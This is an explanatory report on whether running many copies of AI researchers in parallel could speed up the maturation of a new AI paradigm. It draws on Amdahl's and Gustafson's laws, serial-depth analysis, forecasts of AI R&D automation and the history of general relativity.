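# Can many AI researchers working in parallel shorten the development of a new AI paradigm?

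## The question and the ideas it rests on

A research paradigm is a shared core of concepts, methods and standard problems on which a field builds. The paradigm behind today's AI systems is deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a simple neural network that learns from examples, in 1958, but neural networks did not decisively beat older methods of image recognition until 2012. AI companies are now trying to build automated researchers, AI systems that choose, run and interpret research with little or no human help. A laboratory that has one good automated researcher can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. If it ran a million copies, would a paradigm that takes people fifty years to develop take weeks, years or decades?

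Any of these answers can be right, depending on how the steps of the work depend on one another. In a hypothetical field, 1,000 people work for fifty years. The total work, meaning the researcher-time that all the steps take together, is 50,000 years. If that work splits into independent pieces, a million equally able researchers can finish it in about 18 days. But if twenty of the fifty years went on a single chain of steps, each of which needed the result of the one before, a million researchers working at human pace still need twenty years. The time that the longest such chain takes is called the project's serial depth. If each researcher works fifty times as fast as a person, and the experiments keep up, the chain takes about five months. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, generalizes this arithmetic. The hard part is finding out how the steps of real research depend on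 one another.

### Paradigms and their maturation

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the word "paradigm" its present meaning. In *The Route to Normal Science* (1962), he applied it to achievements that draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches and leave them plenty of problems to solve. He called the everyday work on those problems normal science. But he used "paradigm" loosely. Wray, in *Thomas Kuhn The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, finds three main meanings in Kuhn's book. A paradigm can be a solved problem that serves as a template, a theory, or the whole network of theory, values and goals behind a scientist's daily work. Kepler's model of the orbit of Mars is an example of the first, because astronomers adapted it to other planets, moons and comets. Deep learning best fits the third meaning.

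A new paradigm can do little at first. Kuhn described its early success as "largely a promise of success", and normal science as the work of fulfilling that promise. Newton published his law of gravitation in 1687, for instance, but a century passed before anyone built an apparatus that could measure its constant. Darwin's theory of natural selection lacked an account of how parents pass traits to offspring. As Djajadikerta recounts in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Darwin guessed that every cell in the body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs. The guess was wrong, but his theory still spread among biologists before genetics supplied the mechanism.

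Maturation is the work that takes a paradigm from the first statement of its core idea to beating older methods in practice. (Kuhn uses the term for fields, which he says mature when they acquire a paradigm.) Newton and Darwin won over their colleagues with theories that were visibly unfinished. Neural networks were harder to establish because engineers mostly pick whatever method performs best at the time, and for decades that was usually something else. So most of the work that made deep learning useful came long after its core idea was published.

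Having the idea and maturing it also seem to need different numbers of people. Kuhn observed that before a field has a paradigm, its members gather facts almost at random, and each author feels obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations. Once they share a paradigm, they stop arguing over fundamentals, agree on which experiments are worth doing, and can specialise. If so, a million extra researchers would find more to do during maturation than before the core idea exists, though it's unclear whether they could do it all at once.

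### Copies, speed and judgement

Automation can add research effort by supplying more researchers, faster researchers or better ones. Baking a loaf of bread shows that these differ. One baker needs about three hours and 25 minutes: 20 minutes to mix and knead, 90 for the dough to rise, 10 to shape it, 45 for a second rise and 40 in the oven. Ten bakers need almost as long, because they can weigh the flour and heat the oven at the same time, but nobody can shape dough that has not risen. They can, however, bake ten loaves in that time.

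A single baker who works ten times as fast saves 27 minutes on the kneading and shaping, but the rising and baking still take 175 minutes. Research has the same kind of wait, called experiment latency, which is the calendar time between starting an experiment and having its result.

Judgement matters when the baker is inventing a recipe. Suppose a novice needs eight trial loaves, because each result suggests the next change. That takes more than 27 hours. An expert who guesses better might need three loaves, or about ten hours. Ten novices could also bake ten different recipes at once and compare them, which may well cut the number of rounds. A large part of the dispute is about how much parallel trials can do the same in research.

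Running more copies of an AI researcher and running each copy faster use the same chips, so a laboratory can trade one for the other. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human and running at fifty times human speed. By their figures, the same chips could run roughly ten million researchers at human speed. Either way, the company gets ten million researcher-years of thought per calendar year. But a line of reasoning that would take one person 25 years would take six months at the faster speed and still take 25 years with ten million researchers at human speed.

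Greenblatt and Lifland use this imaginary automated company to estimate how much automation would speed up AI research. They compare it with an ordinary laboratory, where 4,000 people work for a year, and a weaker one, where 800 people, none better than today's median researcher, work for one week. All three have the same total computing power. They argue that anyone who expects the weaker laboratory to achieve far less than the ordinary one should expect the automated company to achieve far more. Their best guess is that the automated company would make algorithmic progress about twenty times as fast as the ordinary laboratory.

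They heavily discount the number of staff in reaching that guess. The automated company has fifty times the staff of the ordinary one, and they raise that fifty to the power 0.3, which reduces it to a little over three. They don't apply a comparable discount to speed, although their factor of fifty for speed already includes a factor of three for working around the clock. The twentyfold figure is a guess based on intuition, as they acknowledge in the title of their essay. It covers all the advantages together, so it doesn't support the idea that copies alone would be enough.

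Copies of one AI model are also limited by their similarity. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doing the same research twice adds little. Copies tend to share their biases, and he suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that this problem has been solved. Djajadikerta argues that automated research systems tend to rate a new idea by its fit with existing science, and that the first idea of a new paradigm fits badly. A million copies with this tendency would all pass over the same idea.

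However, a new copy can start with everything existing copies have learned, and Trammell expects a large one-time gain from sharing code and experiment logs without years of training. He also thinks developers could eventually make teams of AI researchers more varied than human teams, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains.

### What automated researchers do in late 2026

OpenAI has measured how its own research staff use agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35% over the same months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents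 finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Part of the rise may be due to how people used the agents, because the mix of tasks changed and researchers may have learned what to delegate. Performance also varies widely by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

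Much of the change at OpenAI is in the number of agents at work. In October, the average researcher's agents ran for a combined 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, eleven times as much as before, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. The Rundown AI rightly adds that running time is a poor measure of output quality.

The agents' research judgement still lags behind, though this is changing. OpenAI's interviewees complained about it. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the interviewers sampled, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), a report with the same main title, stated that people still set the company's research priorities and decide which ideas and results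 to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents had completed successfully in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

Some evidence suggests that AI assistance is already speeding up progress. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as in the past (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the difference. That estimate and OpenAI's figures cover work within deep learning, which already has methods, benchmarks and software, so they are only indirect evidence of how well agents would work on a paradigm that has none of these yet.

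### The claim under test and the main positions

People who doubt that a million copies would help much usually have a single picture in mind, of a long road that everyone must walk at the same pace. The picture contains three separate claims:

1. Building a paradigm involves chains of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before.

2. The chains are long, so that they account for much of the time that past paradigms took.

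3. Adding copies cannot shorten the chains.

It is hard to deny that such chains exist. Kuhn's account of how Coulomb found the law of electrical attraction in the eighteenth century contains a clear example. Earlier experimenters had measured electrical forces with ordinary pan balances and found no simple regularity, and a thousand more people using the same method would probably have found none either. Coulomb succeeded with a special apparatus that measured the force between point charges. He had a reason to build it only because others had already recognised that every particle of what they called electric fluid acts on every other at a distance.

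The length of the chains is much harder to establish, because the time a paradigm took includes other delays as well as dependent steps. Wray puts about seventy years between Copernicus's book and the acceptance of his system. Some of that time must have gone on persuasion, since Kuhn held that scientists trained under an old theory are slow to give it up. Years when hardly anyone worked on a problem, or when nobody would pay for the equipment, look the same in a chronology as years of dependent steps. The total time is therefore an upper limit on the serial depth of the path people followed, and the true depth could be far lower.

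More copies of an AI researcher may shorten a chain of research steps even when the steps depend on one another. Several teams can start on the likely next steps before the current result is in, then abandon the ones it rules out. Better tools can also let researchers do in parallel what they would otherwise do in sequence. In Trammell's example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. But an accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Even if more copies don't help, faster researchers could get through the chain sooner, and better ones might find a shorter chain.

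Nate Soares, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), holds that the hardest theoretical work is mostly serial. The online discussion *how to parallelize inherently serial theory work* summarises his view that such work seems to need a researcher who retreats "to a mountain lair for a handful of years". His examples are Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. In both cases one person thought for years, but neither shows that a well-organised crowd would have needed as long.

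*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, comes closest to the view that the work is mostly divisible. Forethought expects that shortly after AI systems can fully automate AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, making AI progress much faster. It counts ideas for new paradigms as part of that progress, alongside small gains in efficiency. If the improved systems speed up research in turn, dramatically more advanced systems could follow within months, even with no additional chips. Forethought sees obstacles in the limited computing power for experiments and in training runs that last for months, but thinks there are plausible ways around both.

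Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, has built a growth model in which the tools for dividing and recombining research limit how many researchers can usefully work at once. He thinks it is an open question whether parallel work can shorten the development of a new paradigm, because the answer depends on how quickly that limit rises. He writes that this empirical question "has barely been studied".

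## How dependent steps limit the gain from more researchers

Computer engineers debated in the 1960s how much dependent steps limit parallel work. Some thought that single computers had reached their limits and that large gains would come only from linking many together. Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, disagreed. Programs of the time spent about 40% of their instructions on managing data, and this work seemed to be sequential, meaning that each step had to wait for the one before. He thought engineers might halve that share but were very unlikely to cut it by a factor of three. On those figures, extra processors could make a computer at most five to seven times as fast. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much.

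### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but the formula that now bears his name takes only a few lines. Suppose one worker needs one unit of time for a job. A share p of the job divides freely among any number of workers. The remaining share, 1 − p, has to go step by step while everyone else waits. N workers then need 1 − p for the serial part and p/N for the rest, so they finish faster than one worker by a factor of

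S(N) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

As N grows, p/N shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − p). The ceiling is 20 if 95% of the work can be divided among researchers, and 2 if only half of it can.

The first few workers add much more speed than later ones. If 90% of a job can be split among workers, the job can be done at most 10 times faster. Nine workers make it 5 times faster, a hundred make it 9.2 times faster, and a thousand make it 9.9 times faster. Going from a thousand workers to a million adds less than 0.1 to that figure.

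Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested the formula on teams of one to five AI agents. Each team had to complete a programming job with twenty subtasks. In the most parallel version, eighteen subtasks were independent; in the mixed version, ten formed a chain; in the most serial version, sixteen depended on one another. The researchers assigned the subtasks in advance to minimize coordination problems. Larger teams gained most on the parallel version, less on the mixed one and almost nothing on the serial one. Even on the parallel version, where the formula allows five agents a speedup of at most about 3.6, teams generally fell short of that bound, although those built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly short. So the formula works for AI agents roughly as it does for processors. But the researchers chose the dependencies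 themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure p for real research.

### Gustafson's reply

In the 1970s and 1980s, sceptics used Amdahl's law to argue that parallel computing was a bad idea. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) reported speedups of 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016 on three physical simulations, run on a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. The serial share of these programs was between 0.4% and 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives speedups of only about 110 to 200.

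Gustafson's explanation was that outside academic research hardly anyone uses a larger machine to run the same problem. Engineers use it to run a bigger one, with a finer grid or more time steps. The parallel part of the work grows with the machine, while the serial part, such as loading the program, stays about the same. Let s′ be the serial share of the running time on the parallel machine. A single processor would take s′ + (1 − s′)N times as long to do the same work, so the speedup is

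N + (1 − N)s′

With 1,000 processors and a serial share of 10%, this comes to about 900, where Amdahl's formula seems to allow no more than 10.

The two formulas are consistent, but the serial share means something different in each. In the example, the serial part takes 10% of the time on a thousand processors, but only about 0.01% of the time one processor would need for the whole job. With that smaller share, Amdahl's formula also gives 900. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, argues that the two laws are identical and that the dispute came from misunderstanding both. Gustafson's result also depends on the serial part growing slowly or not at all as the problem gets bigger (HPCwire, *Compilers and More*, 2015).

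Applied to research, Gustafson's formula gives how much more a larger workforce could do in the same time. For example, a million copies of an AI researcher might apply deep learning to thousands of scientific problems at once. Bringing one paradigm to maturity sooner is a job of fixed size, so Amdahl's formula is the relevant one. But Gustafson's argument shows that the serial percentage of the work is a poor measure of the obstacle. If a field takes on more parallel work, that percentage falls, but the longest chain of dependent steps still takes just as many years.

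### Total work and serial depth

Amdahl's formula also requires a job to split cleanly into a serial part and a parallel part. In *What the $#@! is Parallelism, Anyhow?*, the MIT computer scientist Charles Leiserson points out that few real programs split this way. He recommends drawing the job as a network instead, with an arrow from each step to every step that needs its result. The total work, W, is the sum of all the steps, and the serial depth, D, is the length of the longest path of arrows.

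Leiserson's example has eighteen steps of equal length, and its longest path contains nine of them. The greatest possible speedup is therefore 18/9, or 2, although many people would guess from the diagram that three to five processors could work on it efficiently. In *Races and Parallelism*, a lecture at MIT, Shun (2018) applies Amdahl's law to the same kind of network. Three of the eighteen steps count as serial, which gives a ceiling of 6. This is three times too high because several of the other steps also have to wait for one another.

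A team of N workers needs at least W/N time to finish a job, because each worker does only one unit of work per unit of time. A team of any size also needs at least D, so the job takes at least the larger of W/N and D.

There is also an upper limit, which Brent proved in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974). Suppose that every step takes one unit of time. With unlimited workers, the job takes D stages, each made up of steps that can all run at once. N workers can get through a stage of k steps in k/N units of time, rounded up to a whole number. Rounding up adds at most (N − 1)/N per stage. Adding up all D stages gives a time of at most

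(W − D)/N + D

Good planning matters less than one might expect. Shun shows that if no worker sits idle while a step is ready to start, the job takes at most W/N + D, whatever order the workers choose. This is at most twice as long as the best possible plan would take. A badly organised team could do much worse in practice, because Brent's proof ignores the time workers spend communicating, and research teams spend a lot of time on this.

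These limits apply to the hypothetical field from the start of this report, which needed 50,000 researcher-years of work, including a chain of dependent steps that takes twenty years. Dividing the total work by the length of the chain gives 2,500, the largest number of researchers who could all be fully useful. With 2,500 people, the project takes between 20 and 40 years, depending on how the steps are arranged. With a million people, it takes between 20 years and 20 years and 18 days. Adding still more people could save at most 18 days, even though the chain is only 0.04% of the total work.

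The calculation takes the network of steps as given, although better tools, such as the simulator in Trammell's factory example, could change it.

### A project of 1,000 person-years

Nate Soares proposed a simple model in 2022 that shows how easily a serial share can mislead. He supposed that aligning an advanced AI system would take 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into pieces that take one person five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces of 25 years each, none of which can be finished faster.

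Soares's description allows four people to work on the four long pieces at the same time. The depth, or longest chain of dependent work, is then 25 years, and the maximum speedup is 1,000/25, or 40. Treating the 10% of the work that is serial as a single sequence, with p = 90% in Amdahl's formula, gives a maximum speedup of 10 and a project of at least 100 years. That result is correct only if each long piece needs the result of the one before. If the pieces formed two chains of two, the depth would be 50 years and the maximum speedup would be 20.

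The table gives the shortest possible time for the project under each assumption, with one person working on each piece. The last column comes from Amdahl's formula with a serial share of 10%.

| Researchers | Four long pieces side by side | Four long pieces in sequence | Amdahl's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 10 | 100 years | 100 years | 190 years |
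| 40 | 25 years | 100 years | 122.5 years |
| 184 | 25 years | 100 years | 104.9 years |
| 1,000,000 | 25 years | 100 years | 100 years |

Amdahl's formula gives longer times for small teams than Soares's model does, because it assumes that everyone else waits during the serial work. In Soares's model, the other researchers can work on the five-year pieces during that time.

Forty people can reach the 25-year floor if four of them start on the long pieces right away and the other 36 do five short ones each. If the same forty left the long pieces until last, they would need 45 years. With 184 people, there is one for every piece, so all the pieces can start on the first day and the order no longer matters. A field of a few hundred competent people is therefore already at the floor, and a million more would save no time. This limit is stricter than the discount that Greenblatt and Lifland applied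 to staff numbers. With their exponent of 0.3, each doubling of the workforce still adds about 23%.

Soares allowed for wasted effort by suggesting that the divisible part might realistically occupy 1,800 people for ten years, if only a tenth of them did the job correctly, and then only half the time. Extra copies could help such a field by replacing people who are making no progress. But ten years is still well under the 25 needed for the long pieces, so those pieces would determine the finish date anyway.

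Speed has a different effect in this model, since forty AI researchers running at fifty times human speed would finish in six months. Once a laboratory facing Soares's project has enough copies to cover all the pieces, it should therefore use any further chips to run those copies faster.

The six-month figure holds only if thinking is the only constraint. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers from leading AI companies considered a company that replaces each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They expected that computing power for experiments would probably become a bottleneck. Suppose that five of the 25 years in each of Soares's long pieces were spent waiting for experiments, and that faster thinking couldn't shorten the wait. Researchers thinking at fifty times human speed would still need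 5.4 years, 0.4 for thinking and five for waiting, which is a speedup of less than fivefold.

### Tasks that do not speed up

That last calculation uses Amdahl's formula in another way. Here p is the share of the work that gets faster, and N is the factor by which it gets faster. The remaining work limits the overall speedup because it takes as long as before, whether or not its steps depend on one another. People who invoke Amdahl's law against forecasts of rapid AI progress often mean this, and adding researchers is only one of the things that might fail to speed up the remaining work.

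Steve Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies this argument to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. Lifland and his coauthors estimate how long each stage of the scenario would take people without AI tools or additional computing power. For the last stage, from a superintelligent AI researcher to an AI that far exceeds people at every mental task, their median estimate is 95 years. They then divide by the speedup they expect from AI, which is 250-fold at the start of that stage and 2,000-fold at the end. Newman objects that speedups this large are possible only if nearly every detail of the work gets faster.

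In the comments on the post, he gave a numerical example. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly superhuman at 150 of them and moderately superhuman at another 40, but provides little help with the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so the overall speedup can't exceed a factor of 100.

Ryan Greenblatt replied that this misreads the scenario. *AI 2027* defines a "superhuman AI researcher" as a system that can do the job of the best human researcher, only faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. If such a system runs thirty times as fast as a person, it also does the ten difficult activities thirty times as fast, even if it is no better at them than people. Newman's limit of 100 then becomes 3,000. Greenblatt's argument depends on researchers being faster, so it holds even if more copies don't help with the ten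 activities.

Newman answered that speed and numbers don't help when output quality matters most. He said that many fast AI systems might be worth very little if they chose bad experiments, and people would still have to choose the experiments. Greenblatt agreed that this could be true of weaker systems, but said it couldn't be true of a superhuman AI researcher, by definition. He thought they really disagreed about how long it would take to build one. He also argued that only computing power could limit fully automated research, since AI systems that match people at everything and run ten times as fast can do ten years of human thinking in one year.

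That seems logically right, but it follows mostly from the definition. If an AI system has to be as good as the best people at every activity that could hold up research, then by assumption no unautomated activity is left to slow it down. Newman's example still describes the period before such a system exists, which is the only period for which there is any evidence.

*AI 2027* had already addressed a version of Newman's objection. It describes an AI that chooses experiments extremely well but carries them out no faster than people do. If carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's formula seems to limit the speedup to 2, but the formula assumes a fixed amount of work. Researchers learn more from well-chosen experiments, so they need fewer of them, and progress could more than double. Newman accepted this possibility but doubted that it would offset every bottleneck,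 because AI research includes many other activities, such as cleaning data and designing evaluations. He also expected AI systems to learn to carry out experiments well before they learned to choose them.

Another commenter suggested that Amdahl's law could favour AI. Suppose 200 activities can run in parallel, and people would need one year for each of the first 199 and a hundred years for the last. An AI that was half as good as people at some of the short activities, but a hundred times better at the long one, could finish everything in two years. Newman replied that human AI research isn't held up by a single, highly serial task. If he is right, that also weakens the case that one long chain determines the pace of AI research.

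In a follow-up post, Newman acknowledged that he had misunderstood the scenario's milestones. He had thought "AI researcher" covered only the work of people with that job title, but the scenario's definition included everything that goes into improving AI models. He withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI systems reached each milestone, and said he might raise his estimate of the time needed to reach them. He still found the largest speedups hard to believe, though he said his intuition might be wrong. He also still had doubts about how fast AI improves at messy tasks, and about whether research could speed up so much with roughly fixed supplies of computing power, data and human experts.

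Newman also asked for a complete list of the activities that go into building a new model. Without one, nobody can say whether the share of the work that can't be sped up is 1% or 10%, and so whether the overall speedup is limited to 100 times or 10 times. He helped to organise a workshop on the subject in July 2025. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the workshop's report, says that there was still little data on what AI research consists of. It cites one small study that sorted the work of researchers and engineers into six categories, from creating hypotheses to reading other people's work. The workshop participants disagreed about whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or to level off.

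Even a known share would not settle the limit, because researchers can sometimes do more of one task to make up for a shortage of another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this in a formula for the most research an economy could do if it had unlimited AI labour but people still had to do some of the tasks:

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here L is the amount of human labour, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ, which must be below 1 for the formula to apply, measures how easily one task can stand in for another. If σ is zero, nothing can substitute for a missing task, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's ceiling. With 99% of tasks automated, that ceiling is 100 times the research capacity that human labour alone would provide. If σ is one half, the limit rises to 10,000 times. Without substitution, AI would have to do 99.99% of the tasks to reach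 the same limit, so a modest ability to work around the slow tasks raises the limit as much as automating most of the ones that remain.

Evidence on these tasks is indirect. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent runaway progress if automation advances quickly enough. But it notes that there is no direct evidence on how far processes that simply take a long time could hold progress back, and those processes matter most for serial depth.

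### The novelty bottleneck

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) combines the two uses of Amdahl's law. It considers a person who directs AI agents through a task made up of many small decisions. The agents can handle the routine decisions from what they already know. Liang calls the other decisions novel: the agents can't predict what the person wants, so the person has to tell them. The share of novel decisions replaces the serial share, 1 − p, in Amdahl's formula.

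Liang uses the model to interpret a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. If about 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% is "serial insight generation", the speedup is at most about tenfold, which would shrink a century to ten years. Liang argues that extra agents can't reduce that time to ten months, because each breakthrough depends on understanding the results of the last. He chose the 10% as an illustration to match the forecast and offers no measurement of it.

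Liang models the human effort needed to direct agents. His main result is that this effort doubles when a task doubles in size, however capable the agents are, unless they can handle the whole task alone. He assumes that people supply the goals, and he excludes AI systems that pursue their own. An automated researcher that chooses its own experiments and interprets the results comes close to the case he excludes. His tenfold limit may therefore be a fair guide to laboratories where people still make the important decisions, as they mostly did at OpenAI in 2026, but it can't be applied to laboratories where AI systems make them.

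Liang nevertheless extends the conclusion to AI systems that improve themselves. He says that the serial effort could now be the AI's own, that "insight generation is fundamentally serial", and that running more copies doesn't help. But his equations don't establish this. They treat the decisions in a task as roughly independent, whereas in a chain each step depends on the one before. When he models a team, its members divide the work, and only coordination overhead limits the team's size. For one large task, the best team has 100 people without AI and about 18 with the most capable agents. So the equations limit the total amount of human work, and the claim that insights form a single chain is a separate assumption. If the insights formed four independent chains of equal length, as the long pieces do in Soares's model, the same 10% would allow a speedup of 40.

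Liang doesn't think that AI progress would be slow in calendar time just because insights have to come one after another. An AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person could get through a year of serial thought in a few days. He attributes this speedup to the AI's clock speed rather than to parallel work.

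## Why one research step has to wait for another

Liang assumes that insights have to come one after another. Whether they do depends on why a step has to wait, and there are at least five possible reasons. A researcher may lack the idea that makes the next question possible, or may need the result of an experiment that is still running. People in the field may resist a new approach. The work may need chips, data or instruments from outside the field. And someone has to combine the results that many people obtained separately. More copies of an AI researcher would shorten some of these delays but hardly affect others, and the same is true of faster or better copies.

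### Questions that need an earlier idea

Soares gave Einstein's general relativity as an example of theoretical work that a crowd could not have done quickly. Historians have reconstructed much of that work from Einstein's notebooks and letters, so it is possible to check how much of the time went on dependent steps. Sauer (2004), in *Albert Einstein's 1916 Review Article on General Relativity*, divides the path into three:

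1. In 1907, Einstein formulated the equivalence principle. It holds that no experiment can distinguish a uniform gravitational field from steady acceleration in empty space.

2. In 1912, he began to describe gravity with the metric tensor, a set of quantities that fixes distances and times at each point of a curved spacetime.

3. In 1915, he found the field equations, which relate the curvature of spacetime to the matter and energy in it.

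Einstein had no reason to use curved geometry until he had the equivalence principle. Under that principle, the forces people feel on a rotating disk count as gravity. Special relativity implies that measuring rods laid along the edge of such a disk contract, while rods laid across it do not, so the geometry of flat surfaces fails there. Einstein then asked Marcel Grossmann, a professor of geometry, to find the mathematics he needed. Grossmann soon found it in papers that Riemann, Christoffel, Ricci and Levi-Civita had published over the previous decades, the latest in 1901. Mathematicians had therefore done much of the work in parallel with the physicists, but a physicist could not use it before thinking of the question it helped answer.

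The equivalence principle came from an unusual judgement about what mattered. Norton's *Einstein for Everyone* explains that Poincaré and Minkowski saw no great difficulty in adapting Newton's theory of gravity to special relativity, because there were many ways to do it. In the adapted theories, a body moving sideways would fall slightly less far than one that was not. Other physicists knew of this effect and ignored it because it was far too small to measure, but Einstein took it as a sign that gravity needed a new theory. Having more physicists who shared the usual opinion would not have started work on the problem any sooner.

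But Einstein spent much of the eight years on other things. After 1907, he worked mainly on quantum puzzles and published nothing on gravitation until 1911, although he later recalled thinking about it constantly. Late in 1912, he and Grossmann considered equations very close to the final ones and rejected them. Straumann (2011), in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*, attributes this partly to Einstein's conviction that space must be flat in a weak, unchanging gravitational field. Einstein had warned in an earlier paper that this assumption might be wrong. By Straumann's account, the misjudgement delayed Einstein by almost three years.

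Those years may have been of some use. In Physics Today (2015), the historians Michel Janssen and Jürgen Renn argue that the flawed theory Einstein and Grossmann published in 1913 served as scaffolding for the correct one. In November 1915, Einstein kept most of its mathematical framework but changed its definition of the gravitational field, a change he described as the key to the solution. If Janssen and Renn are right, he might not have trusted the correct equations without some of his work on the wrong ones.

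Colleagues could have shortened the detour by checking Einstein's work. He had convinced himself that the 1913 equations allowed him to treat rotation as a kind of gravity, but when he checked again in September 1915, he found that they did not. Another physicist could have done that calculation two years earlier. Einstein did have a good deal of help, as Janssen and Renn (2015) point out in *Einstein was no lone genius*. His rivals helped too. According to Sauer, a dispute with the physicist Max Abraham showed Einstein how powerful a four-dimensional treatment could be.

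However, a parallel worker can also adopt the first worker's mistake. The mathematician David Hilbert heard Einstein lecture in the summer of 1915 and began his own search for the equations of general relativity. The page proofs of the paper Hilbert presented that November show that he had accepted one of Einstein's faulty arguments and restricted his theory because of it. Copies of one AI model start out thinking much more alike than Hilbert and Einstein did, so they may be more likely to share mistakes.

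Faster thinking would have helped Einstein far more than additional researchers. He needed no new experiment between 1907 and 1915, and astronomers already knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit that he used to test general relativity. Someone who thought like him but fifty times as fast could have done the eight years of work in about two months. Better judgement might also have saved much of the time between 1912 and 1915, but the equivalence principle would still have had to come before the curved geometry.

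Soares suggests, as a rule of thumb, that AI alignment research is easier to divide the closer it is to observing how existing AI systems behave, because many people can make such observations at once. He considers it more serial when it depends on having the right concepts. One reader objected that all his examples came from mathematics and theory, and that engineers divide their work much more easily, citing rapid technological progress in wartime. Another replied that nobody yet knows how to align an advanced AI system even in principle, but that once someone has invented a framework, a huge number of engineers could work within it in parallel.

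The two positions are compatible. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed a vast workforce and pursued several methods of producing bomb material at once, but it began only after physicists had discovered nuclear fission. Kuhn likewise observed that researchers can specialise once they share a paradigm. So missing concepts probably delay the start of a paradigm more than its later development. But Soares's rule is hard to apply in advance, because researchers may need to do a good deal of parallel work to find out which concepts are missing.

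People have suggested several ways to divide theoretical work anyway. Assistants could take over a theorist's chores and literature searches, and specialists could answer technical questions, as Grossmann did for Einstein. Others propose setting up a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine learning theorist and a manager, on the assumption that perhaps 1% will succeed. These measures can shorten a step or let many people attempt it at once, but they don't let anyone work on a question before somebody has thought of it.

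### Experiments that take time to run

In most AI research, a chain of ideas also includes experiments, and an AI system that thinks faster still has to wait for them. A neural network learns through a long series of small adjustments to its internal numbers, or parameters, and each adjustment starts from the result of the previous one. Trammell points out that a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments at once, but only technical advances, such as faster chips, will shorten a single run.

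A laboratory also cannot avoid the sequence by testing every possible network and keeping the best. Trammell considers models with ten trillion parameters, each either zero or one. There are 2 to the power of ten trillion such models, and a device that stored them all using today's technology would be far wider than the distance light could have travelled since the Big Bang.

Suppose a new method requires twenty experiments in a row, each designed using the results of the last. If each experiment takes three months, the series takes five years, and having a million researchers doesn't by itself shorten it. If one-day trials produced the same results, the series would take twenty days. Researchers could also skip experiments whose results they could predict.

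Large training runs are the slowest of these experiments. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how much they would slow a company whose AI researchers keep improving the software that produces their successors. Training a leading model took about three months at the time. Forethought's central estimate was that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress itself doubles. Retraining raises this to six, because the company has to use one doubling to halve the length of training runs instead of making better models. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of its pace takes about 20% longer. The delay is much larger in an extreme case where a single software doubling would have been enough, because retraining raises the number to two.

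Forethought also built a simple simulation, which gave a much longer delay. With typical settings and no retraining, the AI's capabilities grew without limit after about five months. In reality, they would run into some other obstacle around then. Retraining extended this to 16 months if the first training run took 100 days, and to 10 months if it took 30 days. The delay is longer in the simulation because training runs are still long when full automation arrives, whereas the 20% estimate assumes that the company has been shortening them all along.

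Forethought describes the analysis as rough, and both results depend on the assumption that a model needing half as much computation also finishes training in half the time. For that to happen, the company must be able to spread the work over enough chips. Forethought warns that retraining could otherwise slow progress much more. Some improvements need no retraining, however, such as better prompts and tools or more efficient ways of running an existing model.

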